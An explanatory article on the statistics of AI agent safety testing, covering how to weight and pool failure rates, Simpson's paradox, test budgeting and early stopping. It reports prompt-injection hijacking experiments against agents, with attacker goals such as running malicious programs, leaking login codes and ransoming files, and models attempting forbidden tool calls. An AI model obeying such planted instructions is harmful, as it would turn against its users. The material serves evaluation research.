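| Stratum | Scenarios | Failures | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, low risk | 240 | 12 | 5% | 1.4 points |
| Email, medium risk | 120 | 12 | 10% | 2.7 points |
| Payments, high risk | 40 | 12 | 30% | 7.2 points |

Most evaluators would divide the 36 failures by the 400 scenarios and report 9%. This looks like a calculation without weights, but it uses each stratum's share of the scenarios:

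0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 9%

The standard error of the pooled failure rate is 1.4 points. If the designers add another 400 calendar scenarios and the agent fails 5% of those too, the pooled failure rate drops to 7%, even though the agent is no safer.

A benchmark's weights can arise by accident, as they do in AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent with instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so an environment's weight depends on the product of the two counts. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, part of a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, describes a later version. By default, that version's office environment has 42 user tasks and 15 attacker goals, which make 630 of the 1,014 pairs,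 or 62%. The environment for Slack, a workplace messaging app, has 20 tasks and 5 goals, which make 10% of the pairs. A simple average therefore gives office work about six times the weight of Slack.

### Choosing the weights

The right weights for pooling the three strata above depend on the question being asked. Suppose 80% of the hazardous situations logged for a company's agent involve the calendar, 19% email and 1% payments, and a failure costs about $5, $50 and $2,000 respectively.

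| Weights | Calendar, email, payments | Pooled rate | Standard error | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario count | 60%, 30%, 10% | 9.0% | 1.4 points | What share of this test does the agent fail? |
| Equal | 33% each | 15.0% | 2.6 points | How often does the agent fail in an average stratum? |
| Deployment frequency | 80%, 19%, 1% | 6.2% | 1.2 points | In what share of the hazardous situations at this company would the agent fail? |
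| Severity | 0.2%, 2.4%, 97.3% | 29.5% | 7.1 points | If all three kinds came up equally often, what share of the possible loss would occur? |

The scenario-count figure helps check whether someone has reproduced a test, but it is a poor guide to anything outside the test. Equal weights suit a developer looking for weak spots, because a larger stratum cannot mask the results of a smaller one. However, the equal-weight figure depends on how the designer divided the test into strata. Splitting "calendar" into two strata with the same failure rate would lower the figure from 15% to 12.5%.

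Weighting results by either severity or frequency alone ignores the other. Multiplying frequency, failure rate and the cost of a failure gives the expected loss. Over 1,000 hazardous situations, the agent would lose $200 on calendar mistakes, $950 on email and $6,000 on payments. Payments make up 1% of the situations but would cause 84% of the loss.

The expected loss is very sensitive to the weights. If the true share of payments is 3% instead of 1%, with calendar work making up the difference, the pooled failure rate rises only from 6.2% to 6.7%, but the expected loss rises from $7,150 to about $19,100. A designer who plans to report expected loss should therefore put most of the effort into estimating how often the rare, expensive situations occur.

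Reweighting to deployment frequencies corrects the mix of strata but not the mix of scenarios within each stratum. If the payment scenarios contain only crude scams and the company mostly receives sophisticated ones, the 30% is wrong for that company whatever weight it gets. Reweighting also can't supply results for a stratum that wasn't tested. If the three strata cover only 95% of the company's hazardous situations, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5.9%, if the agent never fails in the other 5%, to 10.9%, if it always does.

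### A low average can hide a dangerous stratum

If the pooled failure rate is *P*, a stratum with weight *w* can have a failure rate as high as *P/w*, because the other strata may have no failures. With 24 equally weighted strata, a pooled rate of 2.5% allows a failure rate of 60% in any one of them. With 20 scenarios per stratum, this happens when all 12 failures in the 480 scenarios are in the same stratum. EvoRiskBench has 45 equally weighted cells and an overall rate of 4.44%, so *P/w* is about 200%, and any single cell could have a failure rate of 100%.

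The benchmark by Cartagena and Teixeira, which weights its six regulated fields equally, clearly shows this masking. The table shows how often three of the six models attempted a forbidden tool call when someone tried to make them misuse data. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) was neutral.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
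| Pharmaceutical | 10% | 84% | 78% |
| Finance | 20% | 74% | 57% |
| Education | 33% | 88% | 81% |
| Employment | 2% | 52% | 50% |
| Legal | 6% | 56% | 53% |
| Infrastructure | 51% | 62% | 83% |
| All six | 20% | 69% | 67% |

Claude's 20% describes its behavior well in finance but poorly in employment or infrastructure. The percentages are rough because each field has only seven attack scenarios, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2% to 51%.

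Averaging across models can also hide differences between them. Cartagena and Teixeira average each field over all six models, find that education and infrastructure are the hardest, and state that no model reverses this order of difficulty. Their table contradicts that claim. Infrastructure is Claude's worst field by a wide margin, but GPT-5.2 does worse in three other fields than in infrastructure. A company that chose GPT-5.2, relied on the average and concentrated its safeguards on infrastructure would neglect the fields where that model fails most often.

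Pooled results can also mislead in attack tests. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, while one attack in the travel environment never succeeded. That attack required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two. The success rate over all 629 pairs was 47.7%, which is far from the rate in either case.

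Some averages also combine harms that differ greatly in severity. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported an experiment of this kind in January 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an extended version of AgentDojo to attack an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attackers had five goals:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
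- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- send personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was far higher for some goals and far lower for others. The malicious program had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. File theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues it still needs attention because the damage would be so large. A failure to block the harmless email counted as much towards the 57% as a failure to block either of these.

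CAISI then tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance per attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 independent attempts. The 20% that never succeeded must mostly have had success rates of a few percent or less, since even a 10% chance per attempt gives a 93% chance of at least one success in 25. Success rates therefore varied widely between attacks, which can't be seen from the 57% average alone. That average applies to an attacker who gets a single attempt, while the 80% figure is more relevant for one who can easily retry.

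These results are for models that are now old, but agents have remained easy to hijack in some tests. Li and colleagues cite an attack success rate of about 70% for GPT-5.1 on AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. That rate is also an average, taken over five families of attack.

### Rankings that depend on the weights

If each of two agents is safer in a different stratum, which one looks safer overall depends on how the strata are weighted. Suppose agent A fails 2% of low-risk scenarios and 30% of high-risk ones, while agent B fails 6% and 10%. Agent A has the lower pooled failure rate only if low-risk scenarios get more than five-sixths of the weight.

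| Weights (low risk / high risk) | Agent A | Agent B | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 4.8% | 6.4% | A |
| 83.3% / 16.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | Tie |
| 50% / 50% | 16.0% | 8.0% | B |

Each ranking is correct for its own mix of situations, so testing more scenarios would not settle which agent is better. A company can choose between them by finding out whether its own share of high-risk situations is above or below 16.7%, which usually takes much less precision than estimating the share itself.

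Separate failure rates for each stratum also show how a company could benefit from using both agents, which the pooled rates don't show. If the company can recognize high-risk jobs in advance, it could give them to B and the rest to A. If 10% of jobs are high-risk, the combined failure rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, well below that of either agent alone.

In Cartagena and Teixeira's results, Grok's failure rate is lower than GPT-5.2's in five of the six fields, by an average of 7 points, but 21 points higher in infrastructure. With equal weights, Grok has the slightly lower pooled failure rate, 67% against 69%. If infrastructure gets more than 25% of the weight and the other five fields share the rest equally, GPT-5.2 has the lower rate. The published order of these two models is therefore reversed for a company that mostly runs servers, if the measured rates carry over to its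 work.

The system prompt has an even stronger effect. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a prompt that reinforced safety and one that encouraged tool use.

| System prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-reinforced | 27% | 62% |
| Neutral | 69% | 79% |
| Tool-encouraging | 84% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 fails less than half as often as DeepSeek under the safety prompt but far more often under the prompt that encourages tool use. Averaging over the three prompts hides this difference and makes the models look about equally unsafe. Few companies would use all three prompts equally often, so the average is useful to hardly anyone.

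### Simpson's paradox

In the examples so far, each agent was safer in at least one type of scenario. Pooling can also make an agent look safer than another when it is less safe in every type, if the two agents' results come from different mixes of scenarios. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| High risk | 8 of 20 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
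| All scenarios | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |

B has the lower failure rate in both strata, but its overall rate is almost three times A's because B's scenarios were much harder overall. Only 25% of them were low risk, compared with 90% of A's.

Write *a_h* and *b_h* for the agents' failure rates in stratum *h*, and *u_h* and *v_h* for the weights that their own scenario counts produce. The difference between the pooled rates then splits into two parts:

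Σ u_h a_h − Σ v_h b_h = Σ v_h (a_h − b_h) + Σ (u_h − v_h) a_h

The first sum compares the agents on B's mix of scenarios and equals 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.25 points, so A is worse. The second sum is the effect of the different mixes and equals 0.65 × 5 − 0.65 × 40 = −22.75 points. Together they give −14.5 points, the gap between 8.5% and 23%. The effect of the different mixes is larger than the difference between the agents and has the opposite sign.

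The reversal cannot happen if both agents complete the same scenarios, with the same number of runs for each, and the evaluators use the same weights. Then *u_h* equals *v_h* in every stratum, the second sum is zero, and the difference between the pooled rates is

Σ w_h (a_h − b_h)

If B is safer in every stratum, each difference a_h − b_h is positive. Weights are never negative and at least one is above zero, so the weighted sum of these differences is also positive. B therefore has the lower pooled rate under any set of weights applied to both agents. With half the weight on each stratum, for example, A's rate is 22.5% and B's is 16%.

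The protection also extends to any grouping that the evaluators fixed in advance, even one they never thought to report, because both agents face the same scenarios in every group. This is a strong practical reason to give all agents the same test. Doing so does not protect against masking, or against rankings that depend on the weights when each agent is safer in some strata.

### How agents end up with different mixes

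Evaluators rarely plan to give two agents different tests. The mixes drift apart in other ways.

**Crashed and unfinished runs.** If agent A times out on long, high-risk tasks and the evaluators drop those runs, its remaining results come mostly from easy tasks. Cartagena and Teixeira excluded 75 of their 13,608 planned attack runs because of errors. Of those 75, 40 came from a single combination of model and system prompt, which lost 5% of its 756 runs. That combination's failure rate differs by about 5 percentage points depending on whether all its missing runs are counted as safe or as failures. The difference is too small to matter for their main findings, but it would matter in a close comparison.

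Evaluators may remove a run after it finishes because the grader couldn't decide, the agent refused to start, or the scenario turned out to be faulty. Removing a faulty scenario skews the comparison between agents unless it is removed for all of them, including those that didn't expose the fault.

Adaptive testing can distort comparisons because human testers tend to keep probing where they have found a weakness. In the invented example, B might have faced 150 high-risk scenarios because it failed a few early ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the October 2024 Claude model and tested them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81%. Comparing that 81% with another model's result on the old attacks would make Claude look worse because it faced stronger attacks.

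**Groups formed after the run.** Selecting runs by what the agent did has the same effect, as in the example of the cautious and careless agents. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of Cartagena and Teixeira's attack runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models attempted a forbidden call in 76% to 89% of runs, and Claude's large lead nearly disappeared.

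Models scored on different versions of a benchmark have not taken the same test. For example, Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate for GPT-4o of 47.7% on AgentDojo's original leaderboard and 31.4% in its own implementation. The newer version has 944 pairs instead of 629, excluding the extension for terminal access. The different mix of pairs is one possible cause of the gap. Another is that Inspect handles the agent's tool calls differently.

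### Twelve models on four benchmarks

An overall safety ranking often pools whole benchmarks, treating each as one stratum. Li and colleagues checked whether benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran twelve models on AgentHarm, which consists of harmful requests, and on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both contain instructions planted by an attacker. They used the published scores for ODCV-Bench, which gives models performance targets.

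They measured agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / ( m²(n³ − n) )

Here *m* is the number of benchmarks and *n* the number of models. Each model has a rank on each benchmark, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. Identical rankings give a W of 1. If no model does consistently better or worse than the others, the totals are nearly equal and W is close to 0. For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the rankings are essentially unrelated.

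That conclusion depends on whether a high "security" value in AgentDojo means that attacks failed or succeeded. Li and colleagues calculate attack success as 1 minus this value, which is right only if security measures failed attacks. In the original benchmark, it measures successful attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues write that the security function "checks whether the attacker goal has been met", and Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, also describes security as whether an attacker can succeed. However, Li and colleagues used the Inspect version, whose documentation contradicts itself. Inspect Evals defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets.

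The documentation therefore doesn't settle the direction, but the results suggest that the scale may be inverted. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Inspect Evals' own test in June 2025, attacks succeeded only 8.5% of the time against an older Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. Debenedetti and colleagues also found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but the success rate against GPT-4o was far from 100%.

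Li and colleagues also point out that four of AgentDojo's five environments rank the models similarly. This agreement can't rule out an inverted scale, because reversing the scores in every environment would leave it unchanged. One could check for inversion by reading the log of a single run scored as a successful attack to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W from about 0.15 to about 0.45, as recalculated from the rounded published rates. With a correction for tied ranks, W rises from 0.19 to 0.56. About half of the agreement after the reversal comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks.

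A simple average of the four benchmarks would change too. As printed, GPT-5.4 averages 32% and Qwen 3.5 Plus 22.5%, so Qwen looks safer. If the AgentDojo scores are reversed, GPT-5.4's average drops to 7% and Qwen's doesn't change. Readers who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect a problem, but those who saw a row of 100% scores for three leading models might question them.

Even if the scale is correct, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure unrelated things. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. On AgentHarm, ten of the eleven scored between 4% and 20% on 50 requests each, and their confidence intervals overlap. Such noise lowers W even when the underlying rankings agree.

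A more modest finding doesn't depend on the AgentDojo results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed 6% of the requests in AgentHarm, where users ask for something harmful. On ODCV-Bench, where the pressure comes from a performance target, Claude failed 12% of the time and Gemini 45%, with intervals that don't overlap. A score on one benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a score on the other.

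### The case for pooling

The strongest argument for a pooled estimate is precision. With a failure rate of 20% and 20 scenarios in each of 24 strata, the standard error is 8.9 points for one stratum and 1.8 points for the equally weighted average of all of them. The individual rates are so noisy that reading them one by one can mislead as badly as the average does. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 10% in every stratum. The chance that at least one of the 24 will have an observed rate of 25% or more is still 65%, and a reader looking for the worst stratum will pick one that is no worse than the others.

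Pooling also makes rankings more stable. Suppose one agent has a true failure rate of 10% in every stratum and another has 20%. If each is tested on its own sample of 20 scenarios in a stratum, the worse agent will have fewer failures 13% of the time. Across 24 strata, it would look safer in about three, and someone could easily conclude that it is especially competent in those areas. Over all 480 scenarios, it would almost never look safer. Combining several benchmarks can stabilize rankings in a similar way.

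A company that must choose one agent for all its work can't act on 24 separate answers. It has to weigh the strata against each other, and explicit weights are easier to criticize than an overall impression. For the individual rates, partial pooling is a compromise that uses information from the other strata to help estimate the rates in strata with few scenarios.

### Reporting the strata, the weights and the pooled rate together

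A report can keep the advantages of pooling by publishing the pooled rate together with everything that went into it. For the example with three strata and deployment weights, one small table is enough:

| Stratum | Weight | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, low risk | 80% | 12 of 240 | 5.0% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
| Email, medium risk | 19% | 12 of 120 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
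| Payments, high risk | 1% | 12 of 40 | 30.0% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| Pooled | 100% | – | 6.2% | 3.8% to 8.6% |

The pooled row has no failure count because 36 of 400 would suggest a rate of 9%, which ignores the weights. A bank that handles mostly payments can use the counts for each stratum to recalculate the pooled rate and its standard error with its own weights. The report should also give the source of the weights, the number of runs missing from each stratum, and the reasons they are missing.

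Evaluators should choose the main set of weights before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the set that favors their preferred agent, as the example of agents A and B shows. When other weights are also plausible, evaluators can add the pooled rate under each. When comparing two agents, they can also report the weight at which the ranking changes, which in that example is 16.7% for high-risk situations.

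A release rule can use both pooled and per-stratum figures. A company might require a pooled failure rate below 10% and an upper confidence limit below 20% in every high-risk stratum. The agent in the table comfortably meets the first condition but fails the second, because the upper limit on its failure rate for high-risk payments is 45%.

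## Dividing a testing budget among strata

Suppose a company can afford to test its agent on 400 scenarios, divided among three strata. Of the hazardous situations the agent meets at work, 70% are low risk, 25% are medium risk and 5% are high risk. The agent fails in 2% of the low-risk situations, 10% of the medium-risk ones and 40% of the high-risk ones, though the company doesn't know this yet. With these weights, the pooled failure rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.9%. How the company divides the 400 scenarios affects how precisely the test estimates the pooled rate and the rate in each stratum, but doesn't change the pooled rate itself.

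### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation follows the weights, which gives 280 low-risk, 100 medium-risk and 20 high-risk scenarios. Equal allocation puts about 133 in each stratum. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the standard error of the pooled estimate. With a term for cost, the rule is

n_h ∝ W_h S_h / √c_h

where *W_h* is the weight of stratum *h*, *c_h* is the cost of one more scenario in it, and *S_h* is the standard deviation of a single result. For safe-or-unsafe results, S_h = √( p_h(1 − p_h) ), which is largest at a failure rate of 50%.

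One more scenario in stratum *h* costs *c_h* and lowers the variance of the pooled estimate by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If the reduction per dollar is larger in one stratum than in another, moving money to the first improves the estimate. The best division therefore makes the reduction per dollar equal in all strata, and solving for *n_h* gives the allocation formula.

If all scenarios cost the same, W_h S_h is 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098 for low risk, 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 for medium risk and 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245 for high risk. Dividing the 400 scenarios in those proportions gives 198, 152 and 50.

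| Allocation | Low | Medium | High | Standard error, pooled rate | Standard error, high-risk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 280 | 100 | 20 | 1.10 points | 11.0 points |
| Equal | 134 | 133 | 133 | 1.09 points | 4.2 points |
| Neyman | 198 | 152 | 50 | 0.99 points | 6.9 points |
| Square root of the weight | 215 | 128 | 57 | 1.00 points | 6.5 points |
| At least 100 high-risk, rest by Neyman | 170 | 130 | 100 | 1.03 points | 4.9 points |

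Neyman allocation gives the most precise pooled rate, and proportional allocation would need about 495 scenarios to match it. The differences are small because moderate departures from the best division barely affect the pooled standard error. Allocating by the square root of the weight does almost as well here without using the failure rates, partly because the rarer strata happen to have higher failure rates.

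*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found similar gains when estimating the performance of language models. Each stratum contains questions for which another model's answers vary in meaning by a similar amount. Compared with plain random sampling, equal and proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, and an approximate version of Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%.

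Differences in cost can change the division a lot. Suppose a high-risk scenario costs four times as much as the others because an expert has to write and check it, and the budget would pay for 400 ordinary scenarios. The optimal allocation is then 177, 135 and 22 scenarios. The standard error of the high-risk rate is 10.4 points, nearly as large as under proportional allocation.

### Protecting the rare, severe stratum

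Twenty high-risk scenarios are too few for a useful estimate of the high-risk failure rate. If the agent fails 8 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%. The pooled standard error does not reflect this imprecision, because it is almost the same with 20 high-risk scenarios as with 133. A stratum with 5% of the weight contributes little to the error of the pooled estimate, even if its own failure rate is poorly measured.

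Neyman allocation helps in this example only because the agent fails so many high-risk scenarios. If it failed 1% of them, the formula would give that stratum 11 scenarios. The agent would probably pass all 11, but even then the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 24%. Choosing sample sizes to make the pooled estimate as precise as possible can therefore leave too few high-risk scenarios to show that a safe agent is safe in that stratum, where failures matter most.

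The division is very different if the company wants to estimate its expected loss instead. If each failure costs $5 in the low-risk stratum, $50 in the medium and $2,000 in the high, the Neyman formula assigns them 4, 28 and 368 scenarios respectively. That is sensible for estimating the loss, but four scenarios provide almost no information about low-risk work.

A practical compromise is to set a minimum for each stratum whose own rate matters, then allocate the remaining scenarios using the Neyman formula. Requiring 100 high-risk scenarios reduces the standard error for that stratum from 6.9 points to 4.9 and raises the pooled standard error only from 0.99 to 1.03. The minimum should depend on the claim the evaluators want to make. For example, 59 scenarios without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%.

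Minimum sample sizes can use up the budget when there are many strata. In the grid of eight tool categories and three risk levels, 59 scenarios in each of the eight high-risk cells would take 472 of the 480 scenarios. The designers would have to merge cells, add scenarios or accept weaker claims about some cells.

### Planning with a pilot

Neyman allocation requires an estimate of each stratum's failure rate before the test has measured it. Evaluators can get rough estimates from results for an earlier version of the agent. Otherwise, they can use a two-stage design, in which they run a small pilot to estimate the spread in each stratum and then use the formula to allocate the remaining scenarios.

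*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes such a procedure for language models. The procedure queries the model a fixed number of times on each question, calculates the standard deviation for each question, and divides the remaining queries in proportion to those standard deviations. Each question is a stratum of equal weight, so the procedure determines how often to repeat existing questions, whereas a designer of strata usually has to decide how many new scenarios to write.

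A small pilot can lead to a very poor allocation when failures are rare. Suppose the company starts with 20 scenarios per stratum. If the agent fails 2% of low-risk scenarios, it has a 67% chance of passing all 20 in the pilot. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum is then zero, so the formula assigns it no more scenarios, even though it has 70% of the weight. The final estimate of the low-risk failure rate is 0%, which makes the pooled estimate about 1.4 percentage points too low on average. The textbook standard error for the stratum is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

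This is an extreme case of a known weakness, which is that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Cai and Rafi that showed this.

Evaluators can limit the damage from an unlucky pilot by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each stratum when planning. If the pilot has 0, 2 and 8 failures, the planning rates become 1/22, 3/22 and 9/22. The final allocation is then 228, 134 and 38, including the pilot, and the pooled standard error is about 1.00 points, very close to the optimum. Evaluators use the imaginary results only to divide the budget and leave them out of the reported failure rates. Setting a minimum sample size for each stratum also helps.

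Evaluators can keep the pilot results in the final estimate, as *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) notes for the same design in quantum computing. The paper still focuses on proportional allocation because that method needs only the stratum weights, which are known exactly in its setting. An evaluator with a small budget and no earlier results has a similar reason to keep the allocation simple.

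Evaluators can update the allocation throughout the test instead of relying on a single pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) does this with Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for the uncertain quantities and allocates tests as if those values were true. A stratum with few results still has a wide range of plausible failure rates, so the method is less likely to stop testing it after a few chance successes. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, the proof that this method approaches the ideal allocation applies as the budget grows, so it offers limited reassurance for a test of 400 scenarios.

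### Stopping a test early

Evaluators can also save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear, but an ordinary 95% interval is not valid for this purpose. Suppose an agent's failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit, and evaluators recalculate the interval after every batch, stopping the first time it excludes the limit. Each recalculation is another opportunity for random variation to push the interval entirely above or below the limit. Stopping then makes the false result final, even if the next batch would have reversed it.

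For results that roughly follow a bell curve, checking them at five equally spaced points raises the chance of a false result from 5% to about 14%, and ten such checks raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false result is eventually certain.

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a false result at 5%.

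Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets evaluators check the results after every run. They first choose an acceptable failure rate, say 10%, and an unacceptable one, say 20%. After each run they update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all results so far if the failure rate is 20%, divided by their probability if it is 10%. An unsafe run multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and a safe run multiplies it by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89.

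If α is the permitted chance of rejecting an acceptable agent and β the permitted chance of accepting an unacceptable one, the stopping rule is:

- reject the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- accept it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, continue

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the thresholds are 18 and 0.105. Five unsafe runs in a row are enough to reject the agent, and 20 safe runs in a row are enough to accept it.

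Evaluators can check the ratio after every run without breaking this rule. If the true failure rate is 10%, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however many runs they add. Because the ratio is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 18 is at most 1 in 18, or 5.6%. This limit is slightly above the intended 5% because Wald's thresholds are approximations. A rejection threshold of 20 would keep the chance at or below 5%.

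The test takes about 54 runs on average if the failure rate is 10% or 20%, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 100. If the true rate is between them, the average rises to about 80 and some tests continue well past 100. Evaluators therefore need a maximum number of runs and a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that reach it.

Early stopping is better suited to a release decision than to estimating a failure rate. A test that stops after five consecutive unsafe runs has an observed failure rate of 100%, which almost certainly exaggerates the true one. If the first 20 scenarios are variants of one template, the test may accept an agent that has merely learned to handle that template, so evaluators should shuffle the scenarios. If they want a verdict on the whole stratum, they should also use a new scenario for each run.

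### The savings in AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. The software counts passes instead of failures and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

Bhardwaj gives an example in which the pass rate may have dropped from 90% to 80%. The paper reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while the SPRT needs an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse. But the paper's own formulas give about 190, 54 and 54. The 190 comes from a formula for comparing two samples, so the comparison above is fairer. There, a fixed test needs about 100 trials and the SPRT needs roughly half as many.

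The reported saving in the experiments is larger, at 78%. Bhardwaj ran agents based on four models in e-commerce, customer support and code generation, covering 10 combinations of model and task area with 25 repetitions each. The SPRT needed an average of 22 trials instead of 100.

But every agent passed every trial, so 22 is just the number of consecutive passes needed to reach the acceptance threshold. A test for a drop in pass rate from 99% to 89% would stop after 22 passes. The experiment shows how quickly the SPRT accepts an agent that never fails, but not whether it detects one that has become worse. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

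Stopping after 22 trials also leaves much more uncertainty about the failure rate. If there are no failures, the one-sided upper bound is 12.7% after 22 trials and 3.0% after 100. The shorter test suits a developer who checks small changes every day, but not a company that has to show a failure rate below 5%.

AgentAssay adds five other techniques for reducing costs. One compares behavioral fingerprints, such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes with 86% power, but nobody had planted a change, so these detections can't be distinguished from false alarms. Another technique reanalyzes recorded runs and is the source of the paper's headline 100% saving. This can reveal past violations at no extra cost, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version of an agent still requires running it.

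### More tasks, more harnesses or more benchmarks

Evaluators can spend a testing budget on more scenarios, on testing the same model in several harnesses, or on using several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated which of these makes rankings of models more reliable.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, divides the variation in scores by source, such as models, tasks and harnesses, then estimates how much of the unwanted variation would average out in a larger test. Reliability is the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a similar test would rank the models in nearly the same order.

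The data came from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and 13 from the Harbor Index. HAL supplied 29,923 of the 30,859 runs and covered 54 models, counting different reasoning settings as different models. Each HAL benchmark used only two or three harnesses.

On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of harness. A test can therefore rank finished agents very reliably and still provide little evidence of which model is better.

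For one benchmark with *t* tasks and *a* harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

R = V_M / ( V_M + V_MA/a + V_MT/t + V_e/(a t) )

*V_M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V_MA* measures how much better some models do in particular harnesses, and *V_MT* measures how much better some do on particular tasks. *V_e* is the remaining variation. The formula leaves out any harness effect that helps every model equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

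As the number of tasks grows, the terms with *t* in the denominator shrink toward zero but V_MA/a remains, so reliability cannot exceed V_M / (V_M + V_MA/a) without more harnesses. On the HAL benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

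For a ranking across many kinds of task, the formula needs two more sources of variation. With *b* benchmarks and *t* tasks in each, it becomes

R = V_M / ( V_M + V_MA/a + V_MB/b + V_MAB/(a b) + V_MT/(b t) + V_e/(a b t) )

The values below are the squares of the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues estimated for HAL, on a log-odds scale.

| Source of variation | Variance | Shrinks with more |
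|---|---|---|
| *V_M*: lasting differences between models | 0.61 | – |
| *V_MA*: models suited to particular harnesses | 0.13 | Harnesses |
| *V_MB*: models suited to particular benchmarks | 0.27 | Benchmarks |
| *V_MAB*: models suited to particular pairings of benchmark and harness | 0.30 | Benchmarks or harnesses |
| *V_MT*: models suited to particular tasks | 0.77 | Tasks |
| *V_e*: remaining variation | 3.29 | Tasks or harnesses |

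Suppose evaluators run each model on 126 tasks in one harness. With these variances, reliability is 0.45 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.73 if nine benchmarks supply 14 tasks each. Doubling the tasks in each of the nine benchmarks raises reliability only to 0.74. If the evaluators instead use those extra runs to repeat the original tasks in a second harness, reliability rises to 0.82.

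The published projections, which account for uncertainty in the variances, are similar. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine benchmarks raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, whereas running all of HAL cost more than $47,000.

They checked their estimates of the models' general ability against four benchmarks that they had left out of the analysis. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for simple average scores. The higher agreement is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

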